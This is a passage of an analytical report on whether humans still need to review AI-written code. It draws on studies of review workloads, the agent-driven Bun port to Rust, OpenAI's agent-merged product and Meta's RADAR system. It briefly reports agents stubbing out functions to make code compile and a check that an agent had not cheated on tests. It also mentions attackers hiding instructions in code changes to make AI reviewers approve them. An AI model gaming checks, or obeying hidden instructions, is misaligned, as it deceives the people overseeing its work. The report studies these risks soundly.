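Rahman and colleagues do not report how often reviewers asked for revisions to each type of change, so acceptance can't be compared with the work needed to reach it. The closest evidence is the number of human comments. Documentation unexpectedly drew more comments than features or fixes for both Copilot and Devin. Copilot's documentation changes received an average of 1.85 human comments each, compared with 1.67 for its features and 1.04 for its fixes. Codex's changes received almost none of any type.

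Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests needed revision before being merged. An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish these from pull requests merged as submitted.

### Why acceptance doesn't measure the benefit of review

Projects often accept pull requests without recording how they decided, so a high acceptance rate may mean that the changes were good or that nobody examined them closely. In AIDev's curated subset, Codex had the highest acceptance rate and the fewest comments, while Copilot had the lowest rate and the most comments. Copilot's changes may have been worse, or reviewers may have been stricter with them, and these records can't show which.

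Developers also give different work to different agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign GitHub issues to Copilot, while Devin can explore a codebase and choose tasks itself. Li and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were less likely to be accepted than human ones, even though their changes to the code's structure tended to be simpler. Differences in acceptance between agents and humans therefore reflect both the quality of the work and how tasks are divided between them.

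Selection also affects which changes get careful review. A team that expects trouble from a change is more likely to ask an experienced person to read it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which agents' unmerged pull requests were typically larger, touched more files and failed automated checks more often. Such changes may attract more review and have worse outcomes even if the review helps.

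To see how large this effect can be, suppose agents submit 800 simple changes to a project, 2% of which have a serious defect, and 200 difficult ones, 20% of which do. People review 100 of the simple changes and 160 of the difficult ones, and they find and fix half of the defects. The project then merges everything.

Review halved the number of defects in the 260 reviewed changes, from 34 to 17. Their remaining defect rate is 6.5%, more than twice the 3.0% rate in the 740 unreviewed changes, which have 22 defects. Someone who compared only the merged code might wrongly conclude that review does harm.

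The opposite bias is also possible. If reviewers prefer short, clear changes from developers they trust, reviewed code will look good even when the reviewers add nothing. Researchers can adjust for the size and type of a change, but they can't easily adjust for a maintainer's private doubts about it. Duma and colleagues do not control for size or complexity. Like Zhong and colleagues, they describe their findings as associations or differences in activity, not as effects of review.

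METR avoided part of this problem by choosing the patches for its blind review itself, but nobody merged them afterwards. To measure what review adds in a working project, researchers would need to choose at random which changes a person reads, at least among those the project is willing to merge unread. They would then compare later bug fixes and reverts in the two groups. Public GitHub records can show those fixes and reverts, but they don't provide a random choice of which changes were read. They also can't show how reviewers inside a company cope when AI increases the amount of code they have to review.

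## What happened to review when AI raised output

When AI lets developers write more code, a company can find more reviewers, ask each one to review more, let changes wait longer, or merge more changes that nobody has read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that did all four.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The company sells online customer-support software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. It pays for AI coding tools and doesn't limit how much each developer can use them. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

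He and colleagues obtained the company's private GitHub records and its logs of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those that bots opened. No company employee was an author of the paper, but outsiders can't check the data because they are private.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months in which an engineer had none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

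To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using an AI tool, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a typical developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

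The cause of the increase is less certain than the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Whatever the cause, reviewers still received more pull requests.

The increase went beyond routine maintenance. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied the number of new features per developer by 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.9 for maintenance such as dependency updates. These estimates by category are rough because the researchers sorted the pull requests mainly by title.

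### Fewer human reviews per pull request

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment.

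The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, assuming the earlier shares held at that time.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but their written feedback didn't keep up with their workload.

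Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. After June 2025, a pull request the company had labelled AI-written was about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month. It also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision, after adjustment for size. The decline in human review therefore looks more like a response to volume than a sign that people trusted AI code more.

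The waiting times support this. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this threshold then fell. Among those with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The company got faster by sending a smaller share of its changes through this slow queue. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

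Human review became less common at the company, but other organisations may respond differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that in their sample of open-source projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026.

### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as human review declined. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

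Revert rates are more useful because they reflect problems that people noticed after the merge. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. It should have risen if the company had started merging many more changes that quickly and obviously broke its product. The total number of reverts still grew because there were many more pull requests. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with AI use, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

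The overall revert rate can stay flat even if unreviewed changes are reverted much more often than reviewed ones. Suppose a company reverts 2% of human-reviewed changes and 4% of unreviewed ones. If the unreviewed share rises from 11% to 32%, as it did here, the overall revert rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.6%. Better AI models could easily cancel out that increase, even though skipping human review doubles the risk for each change. The study does not report separate revert rates for changes with and without human review, so this possibility remains open.

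Developers also fix many defects without a revert. If the late-fee rule from earlier were wrong, someone would probably correct the line and leave the rest of the change in place. The 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes could include many such corrections, but it could also mean that AI made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

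They did check whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. In the week after merging an AI-written change, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers apparently did more work of both kinds after AI-written changes. The test leaves out repairs by colleagues and repairs made after two weeks, and it doesn't establish that a fix concerned the same code.

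Design problems can take much longer to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old by then. By the time a team notices a poor choice of architecture, other code may depend on it, so the team can't simply revert it.

Automated review also expanded as human review declined, so AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people would otherwise have found. Alternatively, human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts. The flat revert rate fits both explanations. It comes from a company that replaced some human reviews with AI reviews, so it can't show what would happen if a company dropped human review without replacing it.

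### How easily other developers can change AI-assisted code

Counting reverts misses code that works but is hard to modify. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to modify, the participants extending that code should have worked more slowly or produced worse results.

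Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time or code quality. One of their quality measures was CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when a program contains patterns known to make code hard to understand. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. A further analysis suggested any advantage for the AI-assisted code was small at most and highly uncertain.

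The two kinds of code may still have differed in how easy they were to change. If the participants were evenly divided between the phases and groups, the second phase compared two groups of about 38 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The result makes a severe penalty unlikely for tasks like these, but a moderate one is still possible.

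The experiment also covers only one handover on one application. A slight loss of clarity might not matter the first time someone extends a program but could add up over hundreds of changes. Borg and colleagues mention two such risks for future research: AI tools may generate more code than a task needs, and developers may understand less of the code as they leave more of the thinking to the tools.

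The participants worked in late 2024, mostly before coding agents, and used assistants that suggested code or answered questions while a person directed the work. An agent that writes a whole change may make different mistakes. METR's maintainers rejected many agent-written patches over code quality, but nobody measured whether those patches would have slowed down later developers. For code that a developer writes closely with an AI, Borg and colleagues' result weakens the argument that a person must review every change to keep the code maintainable. Their experiment did not vary whether anyone reviewed the code, so it can't show how much review would have improved the code.

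### The cost to experienced developers

Review often takes the people who know a project best away from other work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examined who did the reviewing after GitHub Copilot arrived. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed.

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 with official support for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Researchers at Tilburg University compared 1,660 open-source Microsoft projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++. Microsoft employees were among the few people with early access to Copilot. The researchers measured how activity in each group changed from the year before the preview to the year after it, and attributed the difference between the two changes to Copilot.

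In the supported languages, projects added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Contributors also made 2.4% more edits after submitting their work, even when Xu and colleagues adjusted for the larger number of pull requests. They interpret this as a sign that the initial submissions needed more rework.

The researchers then followed 1,699 contributors, divided into four groups by how many commits each person had made before the preview. A commit is a saved set of edits, and a pull request usually contains one or more.

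| Contributors, by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests opened | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced contributors write more, and that the most active contributors reviewed more and wrote less as a result. The fall in their commits is statistically clear, but the rise in their reviews is less certain, because an increase of that size would appear about 9% of the time even if Copilot had no effect.

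The extra reviews probably don't account for the whole fall in commits. The researchers estimate that each of the most active contributors did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, or 16 fewer commits for every extra review. Some reviews are long, and the study doesn't count time spent helping newcomers outside formal reviews. But there was no clear drop in the number of pull requests these contributors opened, so some of them may have just saved their work less often. The 19% figure measures commits, which are only a rough guide to how much someone produces.

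The pattern in the commits column would also appear without Copilot, because people who are unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, while inactive people tend to become more active. Comparing the most active contributors in the supported languages with equally active ones in the other languages would remove this problem. The paper describes separate estimates for each group, but it is unclear from its equations whether it made this comparison.

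The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, so they measured the effect of its availability. At the time, Copilot was far more limited than today's agents, which can open pull requests themselves. The company He and colleagues studied had a much larger increase in output, and the load on each reviewer doubled. But their paper doesn't break down that load by seniority, so it doesn't show whether the most experienced developers carried most of it.

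If they did, the cost of a review in the net-value formula would be higher than the hours alone, because the company also loses whatever the senior developer would have built or fixed in that time.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

If AI speeds up coding but people can't review the results fast enough, finished software won't increase as much as code does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found such a gap in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people secretly using AI.

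The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A value of 2 means a developer's output doubled.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
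| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These are averages of individual percentage changes, and less active developers had larger gains in commits, so total commits rose by less than 180%.

Colleagues usually review a change after a developer opens a pull request, so review can't directly explain why the 17-fold increase in lines of code in the table became a 2.5-fold increase in pull requests. Review could help explain the drop from 2.5 to 1.3, but so could other work done before a release, such as deciding what to build and testing how the parts fit together.

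A release bundles changes together, and many projects publish releases on a schedule. A project that publishes one each month will still publish 12 a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. The release figure also excludes most of the sample, because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A while the effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor

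G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output when the previous stage supplies 1% more, and σ measures how easily extra input can replace effort at that stage. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If θ were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and no amount of code would raise it by more than 26%.

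The model helps explain how a bottleneck can absorb a large gain, but it doesn't independently show that review is the bottleneck. It assumes that AI's work is useless until a person has reviewed it, unless AI fully automates that stage. The researchers also chose σ to match the gap they were trying to explain. The same value would fit if the scarce resource were design, testing or good ideas for new products.

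Results from app stores suggest that at least one constraint is outside code review. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four software marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Faster code review might not improve the apps and would not help users find them.

The company that He and colleagues studied offers more direct evidence that review can limit how quickly changes merge. Waiting times rose as pull requests outgrew the supply of reviewers, and fell once more changes bypassed detailed human review. But the researchers had no measure of what the additional changes accomplished, so the company may have removed an obstacle to better software or merged more code that its customers didn't need.

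## Projects that shipped AI-written code with little human reading

The customer-support company that doubled its output still had people review about two-thirds of its changes. Two other projects relied much less on human review. One engineer used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used programming tool, into another language in 11 days, and read only part of the translated code. A team at OpenAI had agents write a whole product and made human review optional. People use the software from both projects, so they are the strongest practical challenge to line-by-line review.

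### How agents translated Bun

Bun runs and tests JavaScript and TypeScript programs, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Freeing memory too early can crash the program, and never freeing it makes the program use more and more. Rust, another fast language, frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many mistakes that would free memory too early.

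Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the realistic alternative to porting Bun was a stricter style for its Zig code. Teams have traditionally enforced such rules through code review, but he preferred compiler errors, so the port was partly an attempt to replace human review with an automated check. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

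The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, which divided the job as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents also listed how long each piece of data must stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them.
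2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
4. The first full version did not compile, so agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents fixed crashes in Bun's basic commands and then failing tests, until the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

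The AI reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them found Rust code that called another library to close a connection and then freed the memory before the library had finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it would have freed the same memory twice.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new programs. On Linux, the suite has about 60,600 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner says the agents did not skip or delete any of them. He merged the port on 14 May 2026.

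### What the engineer read and decided

The port added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read them. Sumner thinks a port by hand would have taken three engineer-years, about three times as long.

Sumner instead read "a lot of the code" side by side with the Zig original, though he doesn't say how much, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. People probably didn't read most of the lines, but Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, overstates the case when he calls the result a million lines of unreviewed code.

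Sumner made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also kept the old program's structure instead of redesigning it in typical Rust style, so the team could still navigate the code.

When agents went wrong, Sumner changed their instructions instead of editing the code himself. For example, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins to make the program compile, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. This counts as intervention as this report uses the term, and it affected far more code than he could have read.

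Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried Bun himself. He was then confident enough to merge the code but not to release it. Anthropic's Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The 11 days therefore cover only the work up to passing the tests.

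### Defects and performance after the merge

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the call in every version of the program, but Rust omits the equivalent statement, including the call, from the version that users get. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke in that version, though it still worked in the debugging version. A person comparing the two files could easily have missed the difference too.

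A human reader would have been more likely to catch another regression. The port had replaced a calculated size with the number 64, with a comment next to it marking it as a temporary stand-in. Bun could then store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects hit the limit.

The 19 regressions amount to one per 53,000 lines. If Sumner had read a random tenth of the code, he would have come across about two of them. If a reviewer had read all of it and recognised half, as developers did with planted defects in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the reading would have taken about 210 hours for each regression found. A full reading might also have found defects that nobody has noticed yet, which would reduce the hours per defect.

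*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises another problem, which a GitHub user reported soon after the merge. A function for handling file paths could leave the program with a reference to memory that was no longer valid. Rust is supposed to prevent this in code that isn't marked "unsafe", and this function wasn't. The fault appeared only under specific patterns of use, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. Miri, a tool that detects such faults, now checks a growing part of the code.

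The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. Web servers and development tools ran about 2% to 5% faster on the Rust version.

Kelley (2026) disputes how much of this came from changing languages. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he points out that Zig also supports the optimisation that Sumner credits for the speed gain, and that much of the work to make Bun smaller had nothing to do with Rust. He argues that the team could have removed its bugs by putting more engineering time into the old code. Kelley is not neutral, since the foundation behind Zig lost a $60,000-a-year donation from Bun. But nobody put the same effort into improving the Zig version, so Sumner's figures can't show how much the change of language contributed.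 Bun also claims over 2,900 fixed issues for version 1.4, but its announcement covers everything since version 1.3.0, so that number doesn't measure the port's effect either.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of Sumner's account. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is good evidence that Anthropic was shipping the new version. The software company Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had problems with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. It adopted the Rust version before the stable release because of its own test results. These reports show that the port works in demanding use, but neither measures how many defects remain.

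### Why translation suits this method

In most programming work, someone has to decide what the program should do, but a translated program should do what the original does for any input. The requirements are therefore unusually complete, and a machine can check much of the result. Under the earlier definition, most of the Bun port was routine generation, even though it ran to a million lines.

The same approach has worked on smaller programs. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a run without human intervention in which an agent translated a text-matching engine of about 1,500 lines. The translation passed 122 of 168 tests at first and all of them after several rounds. A separate agent then reran the tests, checked that the first agent had not cheated, and found 11 compiler warnings for it to fix.

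In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the port: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Few projects have tests as thorough as Bun's, and Sumner's project used about $165,000 worth of AI at public prices.

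**Untested behaviour.** Kelley asks why anyone should trust the tests with a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. His objection to the tests is sound, because they can miss new bugs in the same places they missed old ones. But the port also had two other checks. Rust's compiler rejects some of the memory errors that the tests had missed, and the AI reviewers compared the new code with the old. The tests, the compiler and the reviewers all missed the 19 regressions. Running both programs on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the results would have covered some untested behaviour, but Sumner describes no such comparison. Since the merge, the team has fed random inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. This has led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

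A faithful translation copies bugs as well as features. In Bun, the limit on file names exposed a small counting error that the agents had carried over from the Zig code. Comparing the translation with the old program would not reveal such an error, because both programs contain it.

Security also needs separate checks, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. After the merge, an AI security tool reviewed the code in 11 rounds, and the team addressed its findings. According to the third-party changelog *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), the team fixed 36 security problems in the week of the merge alone. The changelog doesn't separate problems that the port introduced from older ones.

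A translation into Rust can also keep much of the old language's risk. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) studied 12 projects translated from C. In the basic translation, 99.8% of functions were marked "unsafe", which in Rust makes the caller responsible for avoiding memory errors. The share was the same in a version produced with Codex, while the paper's own method reduced it to 60.5%. In Bun, about 4% of the code is in unsafe blocks, many of which call libraries written in other languages.

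Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the two look so similar. This helps his team more than it helps a Rust programmer who never saw the original. A commenter in a forum thread about Kelley's post, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argued that the $165,000 was not the full price of a rewrite, because the team must still pay to turn the result into typical Rust. Test results can't be used to estimate the cost of that work.

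### A new product with optional human review

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product from an empty repository, with no old program to copy, between August 2025 and early 2026. The team started with three engineers and grew to seven. The agent Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation, about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and a few outsiders are testing it. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have.

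An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it and requests reviews from other agents. It revises the code until all the agent reviewers approve, and often merges the change itself. People may review a pull request but don't have to.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear goals. As output grew, testing the product by hand became the bottleneck, so the engineers let Codex start its own copy of the application, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance data. They could then set a goal such as "service startup completes in under 800ms", which an agent can check by itself.

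The team also turned design decisions into rules. Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, and automated checks reject code that connects them in the wrong order. When a check fails, the agent gets an error message with instructions for fixing the problem. The team adds useful human review comments to the documentation or turns them into more checks, so a single comment can affect every later change, much as a written rule could in FrontierCode's warning example.

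The team later spent some of the time it saved on review cleaning up the code. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team used to spend every Friday removing what it called "AI slop". For three engineers, that equals 0.6 of a full-time job. Agents now regularly look for these patterns and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The team lets most changes merge without waiting because it considers mistakes easy to fix and delays harmful. In the net-value formula, this means a low L and a high c. Those values are plausible for an internal test product whose users can report a fault and get a quick fix, but much less so for software that moves money or controls medical equipment, where a correction may come too late.

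The table compares what people did in the two projects.

| Work | Bun port | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Set translation rules and used the old program as the standard | Chose priorities and turned user feedback into acceptance criteria |
| Design rules | Kept the old structure | Fixed the layers and the permitted connections between them |
| Checks | Reused the old tests and corrected the agents' instructions | Had agents build tests, code checks and monitoring tools |
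| Acceptance | Confirmed that tests ran, tried the program, and decided when to merge and release | Checked outcomes and handled cases that needed judgement |
| Reading code | Compared a sample with the original | Optional |

*Harness Engineering*, which Martin Fowler's website published as a commentary on Lopopolo's article, argues that such systems can capture only part of what experienced developers know. It advises using them to direct people's attention to where it matters most. Lopopolo says his team is still learning where human judgement helps most and doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

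Both projects used models that the engineers' own employers sell, and neither had a comparison group. Lopopolo gives no defect or revert rates, so his account doesn't establish whether human review would have improved the product. The two projects show that this way of working can succeed, but not how often it does, because failed attempts are less likely to become public. Sumner had set aside a week to see whether the port was possible, did not expect it to work, and might have deleted the code if it had failed.

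### The case for ending human review, and the best reply

Policies on human review now differ widely. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of every change (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

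Monperrus makes the fullest argument for dropping the requirement for human review. He argues that agents can serve the purposes of review more cheaply, and that people who must approve agents' code can't keep up and stop scrutinising it. He also claims that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and that share stays the same while agents leave fewer defects for people to find.

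The claim that scrutiny declines has the best support. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers' written comments did not keep pace with the number of changes. The revert rate stayed flat while human review declined. The evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench scores, but METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed that benchmark's tests.

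Monperrus does not measure the quantities that determine whether review is still worth its cost. Suppose a review costs €100 and catches half of the serious defects. Ignoring false alarms, it is worth paying for when the chance of a serious defect times the possible loss exceeds €200. If that chance is 1%, a possible loss of €500,000 justifies the review, but one of €5,000 doesn't. Better agents will make review unprofitable for low-stakes changes first, which fits his view that people should still approve high-risk ones.

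Monperrus also answers several objections. An AI reviewer may miss a defect and approve the change without any sign of doubt, so he recommends requiring agreement from several independent AI reviewers, possibly based on different models. If the same family of models writes and reviews code, it may also overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to produce, so he recommends adding AI reviewers that specialise in security. In the Bun port, Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. More seriously, an attacker could hide instructions in a code change to make an AI reviewer approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, which is a greater danger for open-source projects that accept code from strangers than for a team whose own agents write everything.

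He argues that reviewers of individual changes rarely judge architecture well, and that teams should settle it in design documents and separate design reviews. Newman and colleagues found signs that teams are moving away from this. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change. Some interviewees explained that AI makes it quick to build a design and see whether it works, so the team considers the design and the code together. If a company dropped human review without restoring those earlier discussions, a person might never examine the design.

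In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards things like design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking whether a change solves the right problem. Developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. AI review may still save time, because teams with the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt it. The survey also had a 9% response rate and measured developers' impressions, not defects. Still, it suggests that people are using review for the kind of checking that a complete test suite and an old program made largely unnecessary in the Bun port.

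The best reply to Monperrus starts from his own exceptions, which include changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. He would have people step in when an agent reports uncertainty or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. The late-fee change depended on such a requirement but would have met neither condition, because it was a one-line edit and the agent reported no doubt about its instruction. His system would have merged it without a human reader.

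## Where to place human checks

A team that can't read every change has to decide which ones a person should check, at what stage, and who that person should be.

### Which changes repay a review

The table applies the net-value formula to four invented changes, with a reviewer's time at $90 an hour. It assumes that reviewers never block a sound change, so a review is worth p·d·L − c, the expected loss it avoids minus the cost of the reviewer's time.

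| Change | Chance of a serious defect (p) | Chance the reviewer catches it (d) | Loss avoided (L) | Review time and cost (c) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, low stakes | 1% | 50% | $2,000 | 10 minutes, $15 | −$5 |
| Complex | 10% | 40% | $20,000 | 90 minutes, $135 | +$665 |
| Complex and too large to follow | 10% | 5% | $20,000 | 90 minutes, $135 | −$35 |
| Routine, handles payments | 1% | 50% | $200,000 | 10 minutes, $15 | +$985 |

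For the complex change, 10% × 40% × $20,000 comes to $800, and the reading costs $135.

A team would gain $630 by reviewing only the two complex changes, but $1,650 by reviewing the payment change and the complex change of manageable size. The payment change is as simple as the low-stakes one, but a defect in it costs 100 times as much. The oversized complex change is as risky as the other complex one, but its reviewer will probably miss the defect.

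The ranking is sensitive to the estimated defect rates. If the payment change had a 0.5% chance of a serious defect instead of 1%, reviewing it would gain only $485, less than reviewing the complex change. A team could hardly tell those two rates apart, since in 200 such changes it would expect two serious defects at the higher rate and one at the lower. Whether to review the payment change at all depends much less on the exact rate, because the review pays for itself as long as the chance of a serious defect is above 0.015%.

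The order also depends on whether reviewers have time for everything. In an hour, a reviewer can check six payment changes and avoid an expected loss of $6,000, while an hour on the complex change avoids about $530. A team short of reviewers should start with the payment changes, even if their defect rate is only 0.1%.

The best remedy for the oversized change may be to split it up. If splitting it raised the chance of detection back to 40%, the review would gain $440 even if reading all the parts took four hours.

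### Risk-based routing at Meta

Few teams know these probabilities for their own code, but a large company can estimate risk from its past failures. Meta (2022) described a policy of reviewing every code change "without exception". But Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that a system called RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

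Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the amount of code in each roughly doubled. Meanwhile, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. RADAR handles a change in several steps:

1. It identifies who or what wrote the change. Programs that make a fixed mechanical edit can skip the risk score and the AI review once people have approved the program itself.
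2. It leaves certain changes to people regardless of their apparent risk, including changes to open-source code and to code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
3. A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in a live service.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is safe, and any sign of a bug or security hole sends the change to a person.
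5. If the change also passes automated validation, it can merge. Agents' changes wait for a set time first, so that a person can still object.

Meta built the risk score on a language model and used it to relax "code freezes", periods when teams stop changing important systems. During one such period in 2024, engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and Meta says the impact on its services was minimal.

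RADAR's risk limits depend on the source of a change. By default, a person's change qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. An agent's change can qualify in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if it follows a standard set of instructions with a good record, which means 60 days without causing an incident, few reverts and few human rejections. Some human-written changes can merge immediately and get a human review later, and those that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

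Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These measured differences don't show the effect of skipping human review, because RADAR picks changes that look safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. With a score that accurate, flagged changes would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if the same person reviewed every change.

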